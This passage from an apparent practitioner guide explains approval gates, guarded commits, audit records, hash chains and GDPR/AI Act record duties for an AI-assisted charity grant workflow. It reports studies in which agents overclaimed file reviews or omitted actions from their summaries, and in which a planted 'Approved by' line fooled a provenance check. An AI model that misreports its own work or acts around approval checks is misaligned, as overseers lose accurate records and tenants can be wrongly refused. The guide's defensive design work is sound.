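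Two other frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, lost no approved work in comparable tests. But LangGraph can repeat actions. Its maker, LangChain, explains that when a person answers, the software reruns the paused step from the beginning. If one step paid a grant and then paused for approval of the covering letter, the clerk's answer could cause a second payment. LangChain tells builders to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

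Few public workflows have an approval gate, and Deng and colleagues examined whether existing gates work. From an archive of 5,606 n8n workflows, they selected 100 with approval paths they could interpret. They ran the steps after the gate with the same content under both approval and rejection, and intercepted outgoing requests so that nothing reached a real service. Thirty-three workflows didn't finish. Two more failed the check that approval led to the protected action, and the researchers couldn't fairly compare the two decisions in another six. Of the remaining 59 workflows, 55 stopped the protected action after "Reject" and four carried it out.

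Three of the four workflows never checked the reviewer's answer, so they sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production and published a social media post whichever button the reviewer clicked. The fourth correctly entered its rejection branch but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing the word to "Pending" fixed the error. On the grant form, the same mistake could release money if another workflow paid every case marked "Approved". All four workflows contain a gate, so a survey that only counted gates would have missed these problems.

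Four out of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 16.2%. That interval allows for chance but not for how the researchers chose the sample. They selected workflows they could interpret, then had to drop 41. They also chose the model cases to be risky. The audit is good evidence that these faults exist in real software, but it can't show how many organisations have them.

### Approvals that go out of date

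An approval can also fail because something changes after the clerk gives it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it from whether the approval is still valid when the system acts. In the earlier example, a clerk could have properly approved the £800 payment before the tenant's sister paid £500 of the arrears. The approval would then have been out of date by the time the workflow made the payment.

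Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank accounts and another framework, Agno. In one test, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, so the transfer would now break the condition. The system made the transfer anyway in all four such runs with each of the three models.

In another test, the person sent a new message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving a different one. Again in four runs with each model, the system made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message. Approved work also disappeared when one agent handed it to another, in zero, one or seven of 16 runs depending on the model. The runs were few and the procedure differed between models, so these counts don't show which model is safest.

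If an approval is already waiting in the framework, a withdrawal has to cancel that stored approval, because telling the agent to stop is not enough. In n8n's Slack gates, the first decision stands and later clicks have no effect, so a clerk who realises a minute later that she approved the wrong refusal needs another way to cancel the approval.

LangChain advises builders to reread outside facts, such as prices and policies, after a long pause. *Right to History* (2026) describes a control system that repeats its permission checks on an approved action, because permissions may have changed during the wait. The system treats a timeout as a rejection.

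The charity should list the facts on which each approval depends and cancel the approval only when one of them changes. A payment depends on the arrears and the bank account, a letter to a landlord on the tenant's consent, and a refusal on the tenant's income and the address it will be sent to. If any change to the case cancelled an approval, a corrected spelling could delay a grant until after an eviction hearing.

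### Guarded commits

Before agents, the person who approved a software change usually also held the login that put it into effect. Now an agent may hold that login while a person approves the change in a separate program, so the agent can act without waiting for approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that prevents this by giving the *credential* for the protected action, such as a password or access key, to a small program called an adapter instead of the agent.

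1. When a case starts, a separate program fixes which version of the grant rules applies. It also fixes the starting point in the *ledger*, a list of decisions that the system can add to but not alter.
2. Another program checks that every route through the workflow to a refusal includes the right kind of gate.
3. The clerk sees a fixed set of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the proposal.
4. The workflow adds her decision to the ledger, with the evidence and a *hash* of the email. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and in practice any alteration to the email would produce a different code.
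5. The workflow asks the adapter to send the email. The adapter compares the request with the ledger and sends the email only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | A case that would fail it |
|---|---|
| The workflow passed through a suitable gate on the route it actually took | A shortcut for urgent cases skips the clerk |
| The reviewer decided under the rules and ledger position fixed at the start | The case uses this month's income limit, but the clerk's decision used last month's |
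| The action has exactly the content that the reviewer approved | The agent rewords the email after approval |
| Any reused decision or automatic rule passes its own tests | The workflow applies one tenant's decision to another tenant |

If the clerk edits the email, the ledger stores hashes of the draft, her edit and the final version, and the adapter may send only the final version. If a check fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the check failed because a decision was missing or invalid, the action can then go to a person for a fresh review.

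If the decision is valid but the outside service fails, the adapter retries with a unique reference made from the decision record. The reference prevents a duplicate payment only if the payment service checks it.

A workflow may reuse an earlier decision only if the same version of the rules applies, the evidence is equivalent, and the original reviewer still has authority to decide. In practice, the evidence must match exactly after software removes trivial differences such as formatting. The workflow must also write a new record that links back to the original decision, and it can't base one reuse on another. Without a match, a person has to review the case. Reuse would seldom save the charity time on refusals, because two tenants rarely submit the same evidence.

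Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the record-keeping on 271,035 traces of past decisions about AI-written code, machine translations and text suggested to writers. They could rebuild the necessary records, and in all 252,386 cases where the data included the content, it matched its hash. They also calculated how many reviews people could have avoided by reusing past decisions, and how often a reused decision would have differed from the person's actual one.

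In code review, exact matching would have avoided 0.9% of reviews, with almost no disagreement. In the writing data, it would have avoided 72.0%, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the writer's. A rule that skipped review for short, supposedly low-risk translations did worse, with roughly 63% of its decisions differing from the translator's. The researchers could use the ledger to trace the problem to that rule.

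The test used old data and didn't stop any live action. The traces contained no proof of reviewers' authority. Nobody tried to get around the adapter or compared the design with an approval system already in use. The check on routes through the workflow also used 999 artificial plans. The results show that software can build these records and that loose reuse is risky, but they don't show that the design would prevent wrong refusals. If the clerk approved a refusal based on the wrong income, the adapter would send it.

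The protection also works only if the agent has no other way to take the action. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. If the agent were still connected to the charity's email account, it could send refusals without using the adapter.

### Effects that nobody approved

An approved action can match its record and still do more than the reviewer expected. In the Maria Santos case, a clerk who approved only the change of status would also have triggered the refusal email and the referral to the debt-advice partner. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which compares what an action changes with what the application approved.

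When the database allows it, EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, lists all the effects it can monitor, and cancels the change if that list differs from the approved list. It also ties each approval to the current state of the records and lets the workflow use that approval only once.

On 12 simulated shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, EffectMatch completed all 36 correct runs and blocked all 117 runs that produced a wrong result. A conventional workflow that cancelled changes only when a tool reported an error let all 117 through. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the tests don't show how often such errors occur.

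EffectMatch can't recall an email. For many outside services, it can only control the request and check what happened afterwards. If it sends a payment request and the reply is lost, it marks the result as unknown and stops later steps until someone resolves it. The charity could check the bank's records before paying again.

### One refusal from proposal to sending

The four conditions for a guarded commit wouldn't by themselves catch a changed email address. They compare the action with a stored decision, and an approved email to the old address would still match. The charity can fix this by borrowing from EffectMatch. It would store the address in the decision, and the adapter would compare it with the current case record before sending.

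The model proposes to refuse a tenant whose income is £1,750, above the charity's £1,600 limit. Its draft email says that the charity has noted her depression. The clerk checks the payslip and agrees with the refusal, but deletes that sentence because the email doesn't need to mention the tenant's health, then approves the edited version. The ledger now contains the clerk's decision, the version of the rules, the tenant's address, and hashes of the draft, the edit and the final email.

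The workflow sends its letters at nine the next morning. On Monday evening, the tenant tells the charity that her husband can read her old email account, and gives a new address. Staff on the evening shift enter it in the case system.

At nine on Tuesday, the adapter finds that the gate, the rules and the text are correct, but the address in the case record no longer matches the one in the decision. The adapter therefore sends nothing and returns the case to the clerk. It would also have blocked the email if the workflow had put in the new address by itself, because the clerk hadn't approved a message to that address.

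The clerk's screen shows both addresses and when the change was made. She phones the tenant to confirm it, since an impostor could have requested it. Nothing else in the case has changed, so she can review it again and approve the email to the new address in a few minutes. The workflow adds a new decision to the ledger, the adapter sends the email once, and Monday's approval can no longer be used to release anything.

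This works only because staff entered the change in time. If the tenant's message had still been unread at nine, the refusal would have gone to the account her husband reads. The charity could reduce this risk by holding a decision while a message from the applicant is unread.

### Tests to run before launch

The charity can test its approval steps on a copy of the workflow, using invented applicants and its own test accounts for email and payments. Staff should check the outbox, the test bank account and the case records, because a workflow can display "Rejected" and still send the email.

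UiPath, a maker of automation software, tells builders to simulate an approval and a rejection, check that each takes the correct branch, and remove the simulation before publishing. A simulated answer doesn't test the real buttons, so the charity should also click both.

| Test | What staff do | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Paired decisions | Run the same case twice, approving the proposed refusal once and rejecting it once | Approval sends the exact email once. Rejection sends nothing and leaves no status that another workflow could treat as approval |
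| Decisions made together | Approve one payment and reject another at the same time, then approve two together | Every approved payment happens once, and the rejected one doesn't happen |
| Timeout | Leave a request unanswered past its time limit | The case stays undecided and goes to a second named person |
| Restart | Restart the software while a case is waiting, then approve it | The action happens once |
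| Duplicate submission | Submit the same form twice, then repeat the test with the connection cut just after payment | The applicant receives one payment |
| Withdrawn consent | Approve a letter to a landlord, then record that the tenant has withdrawn consent | The workflow sends no letter and returns the case for review |

The timeout test matters particularly in n8n, where, according to n8n's *Wait*, a workflow with a limit on its waiting time resumes automatically.

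Fixed steps do the same thing each time, so one pair of runs is enough to expose a fault like those in the four n8n workflows. Detecting a model's occasional failures takes many more. If a model left 2% of approved actions unfinished at random, 20 runs would have only a 33% chance of revealing the problem, and the charity would need 149 for a 95% chance. It needs far fewer runs if ordinary code carries out the approved actions, because the model can no longer leave them unfinished. The charity should repeat the tests whenever it changes the workflow or updates the framework, since the framework can have a fault like CrewAI's even when the charity has built its own steps correctly.

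## What an audit record must hold

Tests before launch can't settle a later dispute about one tenant. Suppose the charity refuses a woman in March and she asks why in June. By then the charity may have changed the form, the rules and the model, and the clerk may have left. An audit record is good enough if someone outside the team can use it to reconstruct what happened to one named person, including which facts, which rule and whose decision led to the outcome. It doesn't need to explain how the model works internally.

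Charities may already have other files that look like audit records. A debugging log helps programmers find faults, so it may show that a call to the case system succeeded but omit what the agent searched for and what it got back. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes an illustrative log from an email agent. The log names the model and shows an approval request entering a queue, but contains neither the email's text nor what the approver saw. A dashboard might show 400 refusals in March without helping anyone judge whether a particular refusal was right. A model's account of its own reasoning is more text from the model, so a sentence such as "I compared the payslip with the limit" doesn't prove that the model opened the payslip.

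*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also proves that if the record omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can use the record to decide whether the system broke that rule, however many other events it contains. For example, if the charity requires clerks to see the payslip before refusing anyone, but doesn't record what was on their screens, an auditor can't tell from the record whether any refusal followed the rule.

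### The record of one grant case

| Item | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the form, workflow and grant rules | Which questions and rules applied that day |
| Privacy notice shown | What the charity had told her about the use of her data |
| Submission and attachments | What she actually wrote and sent |
| Data the agent read, and files it left unopened | Whether it had the payslip, or somebody else's record |
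| Model and instructions, by version | Whether other cases could have the same fault |
| Proposed action and the source of each fact | Where a wrong figure came from |
| Evidence on the approver's screen | Whether the clerk could have caught the error |
| Decision, with the person, time and reason | Who decided, and what |
| Action carried out, with the outside service's confirmation | Whether the money or email really left |
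| Later corrections and complaints | What the charity did once it knew of a mistake |

Software makers often leave the last rows out of an audit record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a chain that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect and any feedback. On the grant form, "email sent" is an action, and a tenant phoning to say the figures are wrong is feedback.

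The record must also link these items to each other. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that a detailed list of events still leaves the reviewer to work out which ones matter for a particular conclusion. Their system connects each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. In the charity's record, "income £1,150" should link directly to the payslip.

The following invented record covers the tenant whose pay had fallen from £1,900 to £1,150. "Ref" marks a pointer to a document stored elsewhere.

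| Entry | Time | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 10:14 | Form service | Form version 12, privacy notice version 5. Received submission 0417 (ref) with payslip, rent statement and employer's letter (refs) |
| 2 | 2 March, 10:15 | Workflow | Workflow version 31, rules version 8. Gave the model the submission, payslip and rent statement, but not the letter. Search for earlier grants returned "none" |
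| 3 | 2 March, 10:15 | Workflow | Model and version; instructions version 15. Proposal: refuse, income £1,900 is over £1,600. Source: second sentence of her answer. Draft email (ref) |
| 4 | 3 March, 11:02 | Approval screen | Showed clerk 07 the full answer, payslip, rule, draft email and a warning about the unopened letter |
| 5 | 3 March, 11:11 | Approval screen | Clerk 07 rejected the refusal and corrected income to £1,150. Reason: "Model used old pay. See payslip" |
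| 6 | 3 March, 11:12 | Workflow | Applied rules version 8 again. Proposal: pay £600. Draft award email (ref) |
| 7 | 3 March, 11:14 | Approval screen | Showed clerk 07 the amount, account and award email. Clerk 07 approved |
| 8 | 3 March, 11:15 | Payment and email adapters | Paid £600 once; bank confirmation (ref). Sent the approved email |
| 9 | 20 March, 15:40 | Case system | Tenant reported arrears of £610, not £640. Clerk 03 corrected the case. Payment unaffected |

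An outsider can see from this record that the model took the wrong figure, that the clerk had the evidence to notice the error, and that no refusal went out. Entry 9 corrects the arrears without altering the earlier entries, so the outsider can also tell what the charity believed on 3 March.

Audit entries take up little space if they hold pointers and hashes instead of full documents, so storage is no reason to leave fields out. In a test reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), such entries averaged 524 bytes. At 1,000 submissions a month, ten entries per submission would take up about 5 megabytes a month, far less than the attachments.

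### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

In the sample, the software that carried out or displayed each step wrote the entry. The charity could instead ask the agent for a summary at the end, but agents' summaries leave out most of what they do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logged actions in 5,851 real programming sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The sessions averaged about 60 actions and a summary should be short, so the omissions aren't necessarily misleading. But the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction. When agents had departed further from their plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done.

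Some agents' reports of their own work are false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had covered them. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. A model judged the wording of the reports, but the researchers used only the logs to determine which files the agents had opened. The grant agent could likewise report that it had checked all three attachments after reading only two. Entry 2 doesn't depend on such a report, because the workflow recorded which files it gave to the model.

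Willison was able to trace how the AI Village's agent found Rob Pike's address only because the project's logs were public.

Other logs have been much less useful. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers ran existing records of agents' work through an automatic rule checker. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. Without those facts, the checker's general rules caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Nian and colleagues stress that an investigator can't later add fields that nobody captured.

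A submission can also contain a forged record. An applicant might type "Approved by clerk 07" into the free-text box, and a program that searched the text for approvals would find it. In the same study, one such planted line defeated a simple data-origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers solved this by tying each result to the call that produced it, instead of trusting the text.

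The record should also include proposed actions that weren't carried out. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which a single component accepts or denies each proposal and writes exactly one entry per decision, with the reason for any denial. On the grant form, the adapter that compares each email with its approval could record every email it blocks. A run of blocked emails to one address might be the first sign of an attack.

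### What a tamper-evident record proves

A record is *tamper-evident* if an auditor can detect later changes to it. The simplest precaution is *append-only* storage, like the ledger of approvals. A hash chain goes further by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

*hash of entry 5* = *H*(*content of entry 5*, *hash of entry 4*)

*H* is the function that computes the hash. If a manager edits entry 4 to remove the warning about the unopened letter, the hash of entry 4 changes and no longer matches the one stored with entry 5. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

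But a manager with full control of the storage could also recalculate every later hash, so the altered chain would look valid. Shah and Kathrotia state that their design doesn't protect against this. The charity can guard against it by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every evening. If anyone then rewrites an older entry, the new chain won't match the hash the auditor holds. Entries added since the last hash was sent are unprotected until the next one is sent. Digital signatures also let outsiders verify entries, and Nian and colleagues rank this as the strongest of their four levels of protection. But signatures don't help if the person rewriting the record also holds the signing key.

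A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry is true. If the clerk had missed the error and approved the refusal, the chain would have preserved the wrong income of £1,900. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged, such as an email the agent sent through a second login. The charity can look for such actions by comparing the record with the bank statement and the email provider's list of sent messages. Entry 4 shows what was on the clerk's screen, but not that she read it.

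### The record is also a store of personal data

A complete record about a tenant contains her income, her bank details and perhaps her account of how her husband broke her arm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete log "a high-value target" for this reason. The AI Village's public logs helped Willison, but they also prevented its agents from promising survey participants confidentiality.

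Append-only storage makes the problem worse, because Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. If the tenant in the sample asks the charity in June to erase everything, it may still keep data it needs to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim. That would normally cover the payment in its accounts, but the charity would struggle to justify keeping her story about her husband on the same basis. It therefore has to delete part of the case and keep the rest.

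| Remedy | How it works | Effect on her request |
|---|---|---|
| References instead of copies | The log holds a pointer and a hash; the document is elsewhere | The charity can delete the document and the chain still verifies. Fails if someone pasted her words into an entry |
| Separate keys | The charity encrypts each tenant's documents with keys used for nobody else | Destroying a key makes the encrypted copies unreadable, even in backups. Fails if a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy survives |
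| Access limits | Only staff who handle audits and complaints can open the record | Erases nothing |
| Fixed retention | Software deletes the record after a set period | Erases nothing until that date, but leaves less to erase |

Fatouros and colleagues use the first remedy in their proposed system for banks, which stores references to sensitive evidence "wherever feasible". This remedy is weak when the evidence is short, because anyone with a plain hash of an income figure could hash every whole number up to £3,000 and see which one matches. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest *keyed hashes*, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. These would also work for incomes. But if the charity used one key for all its tenants, it couldn't destroy that key for one tenant without losing the ability to check everyone else's entries.

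The charity's best choice is to combine references with separate keys, and to use different keys for the free text and the payment documents because it must be able to erase one and keep the other. Access limits and fixed retention are still worth having because they also protect the data of tenants who never ask for erasure, which will be most of them.

Erasure weakens accountability. Once the payslip is deleted, an auditor can confirm that the clerk saw a document but not that it showed £1,150. A charity could welcome erasure requests from tenants it had treated badly. Each deletion should therefore create an entry showing who asked for it, what staff deleted and who authorised it. If a tenant is disputing a refusal, staff should explain before deleting anything that erasure may remove her evidence. Article 18 lets her ask the charity to keep the data but restrict their use while she pursues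 a claim.

### Duties to keep records

The GDPR already applies, but it doesn't prescribe a log of each case. Article 5 requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and a controller that relies on consent must be able to prove it under Article 7. Article 30 requires a register of what the organisation does with personal data, including purposes, recipients and, where possible, time limits for deletion. Small organisations have a partial exemption, but it doesn't cover regular processing like the charity's. The register describes the grant scheme as a whole, so it wouldn't show why the charity refused the tenant. Article 15 lets her obtain a copy of her own data, which would include much of the audit record. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but it prohibits keeping identifiable data longer than necessary.

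The EU AI Act is more specific, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. The grant workflow could be one if the charity ran a council's hardship scheme. The European Commission's examples of systems outside the Act's entry on public benefits include one that only recommends which person or body should assess an application, so an agent that only distributed submissions among clerks would probably fall outside it too.

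*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' use. It lists specific fields, such as who verified a result, only for certain biometric identification systems. A benefits system's log might therefore omit what the approver saw and still arguably satisfy the wording. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many failures come from how people delegate to the AI and oversee it. This is a scholarly argument, not a regulator's ruling, but it fits the grant form, where a refusal can depend on whether the clerk had the payslip.

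The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires the system's maker to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation using the system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets a minimum of six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR also allows an organisation to refuse erasure if a legal duty requires it to keep the data. Each law therefore allows an exception for duties under the other, and it is unclear from either text whether the charity should keep or erase a tenant's free text in month three. If the log holds only references to the documents, the charity can keep the entries for six months and decide separately about the documents.

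Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

### Checking a sample of finished cases

Complaints reveal only some errors. Staff can find more by taking random finished cases and comparing the record with the original documents. If a proportion *p* of actions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is:

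1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of actions are wrong, the checker needs to review 149 random cases, the same number as in the tests before launch, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. On average, those cases would include three errors. If she finds none, the true rate is probably below 2%, assuming she recognises every error she sees. If she catches only 60% of them, she needs 249 cases for the same chance. She also shouldn't check cases she approved herself.

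A random sample can easily miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose 40 of the month's 1,000 applicants write in a language that the model reads badly, and it gets eight of their cases wrong but everyone else's right. A sample of 149 would include about six of the 40 applicants, and there is a 27% chance that it would contain none of the eight errors. If it contained one, staff might conclude from one error in 149 cases that the workflow was doing well, even though a fifth of that group got wrong results. A random sample of 14 cases from those 40 applicants would have a better than 95% chance of including an error.

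The charity therefore needs separate samples for groups that the model might treat differently, such as people who send handwritten letters or have irregular wages. It can identify these groups from the submissions. Checking for differences by ethnicity or disability is harder, because the charity would have to collect sensitive data it doesn't otherwise need. It could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer this information after they receive their decisions, though those who reply may not be typical.

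### Finding and helping everyone affected

Suppose that on 16 March a sample check finds that the clerk approved a refusal based on a tenant's old pay. The record of that refusal lists version 15 of the instructions, as the sample record does. Staff compare versions and find that version 15, which went live on 26 February, has the model use the first income figure in an answer. The errors in the two records probably have the same cause, so there may be more.

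Lineage lets staff trace the fault in both directions. They go back from the wrong refusal to the income figure, and then to the instructions that produced it. Next, they go forward from version 15 to every income figure it produced, and to every email, list and spreadsheet made from those figures. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends W3C PROV, a general standard for describing where data came from, to agents' steps, so that investigators can follow an error from one agent's output into another's input.

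Suppose the workflow has handled 600 submissions under version 15, and in 90 of them it took the income from an answer containing more than one figure. Rereading those 90 at ten minutes each takes 15 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 600. Staff find 30 wrong incomes. In 17 of these cases the right figure leads to the same decision, and in one a clerk stopped a wrong refusal. The charity wrongly refused the other 12 tenants. Staff should also check a sample of the remaining 510 submissions, in case the fault affected those people in an unexpected way.

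An audit record needs the links between pieces of data to trace a fault reliably to the step that caused it. In Shah and Kathrotia's test of 120 runs with faults they had inserted, the full record identified that step in 98.3% of runs. Without the links, this fell to 48.3%.

The charity's repair could then go as follows.

1. **Stop the harm.** Staff suspend all refusals, including those waiting to go out, and decide urgent cases by hand. Payments can continue if the fault can't affect them.
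2. **Protect the evidence.** They pause automatic deletion for the affected cases before correcting anything.
3. **Undo what they can.** They correct the incomes with automatic emails switched off.
4. **Correct the copies.** They fix the trustees' spreadsheet and tell the debt-advice partner. Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires a controller to pass corrections on to anyone to whom it disclosed the data.
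5. **Reopen the decisions.** A clerk with the full file decides the 12 cases again, without waiting for the tenants to appeal.
6. **Tell the tenants.** The charity explains the mistake, the new decision and how to complain. A tenant whom the delay has harmed may be able to claim compensation.

The charity may also have to notify a regulator, depending on what went wrong. Under the GDPR, a *personal data breach* is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. The 12 refusals broke a different rule by using inaccurate data, but they probably weren't personal data breaches. Sending one tenant's financial details to another tenant with the same name would be a breach. The charity would then have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it was unlikely to put people at risk.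 If the risk was high, the charity would also have to tell those affected without undue delay. It must document every breach, including any it doesn't have to report. The European Commission's pending Digital Omnibus proposal would relax the reporting rule.

If the system were high-risk and the AI Act's duties had started, the charity would have a separate duty to suspend use of the system when it had reason to think that normal use posed a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It would also have to inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority. If there were a serious incident, it would have to inform the maker immediately, and then the authorities.

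Before switching refusals back on, the charity should write version 16 of the instructions and run it on the 90 submissions its staff have just reread, since the charity now knows the right income for each. A manager then approves the new version as a design change.
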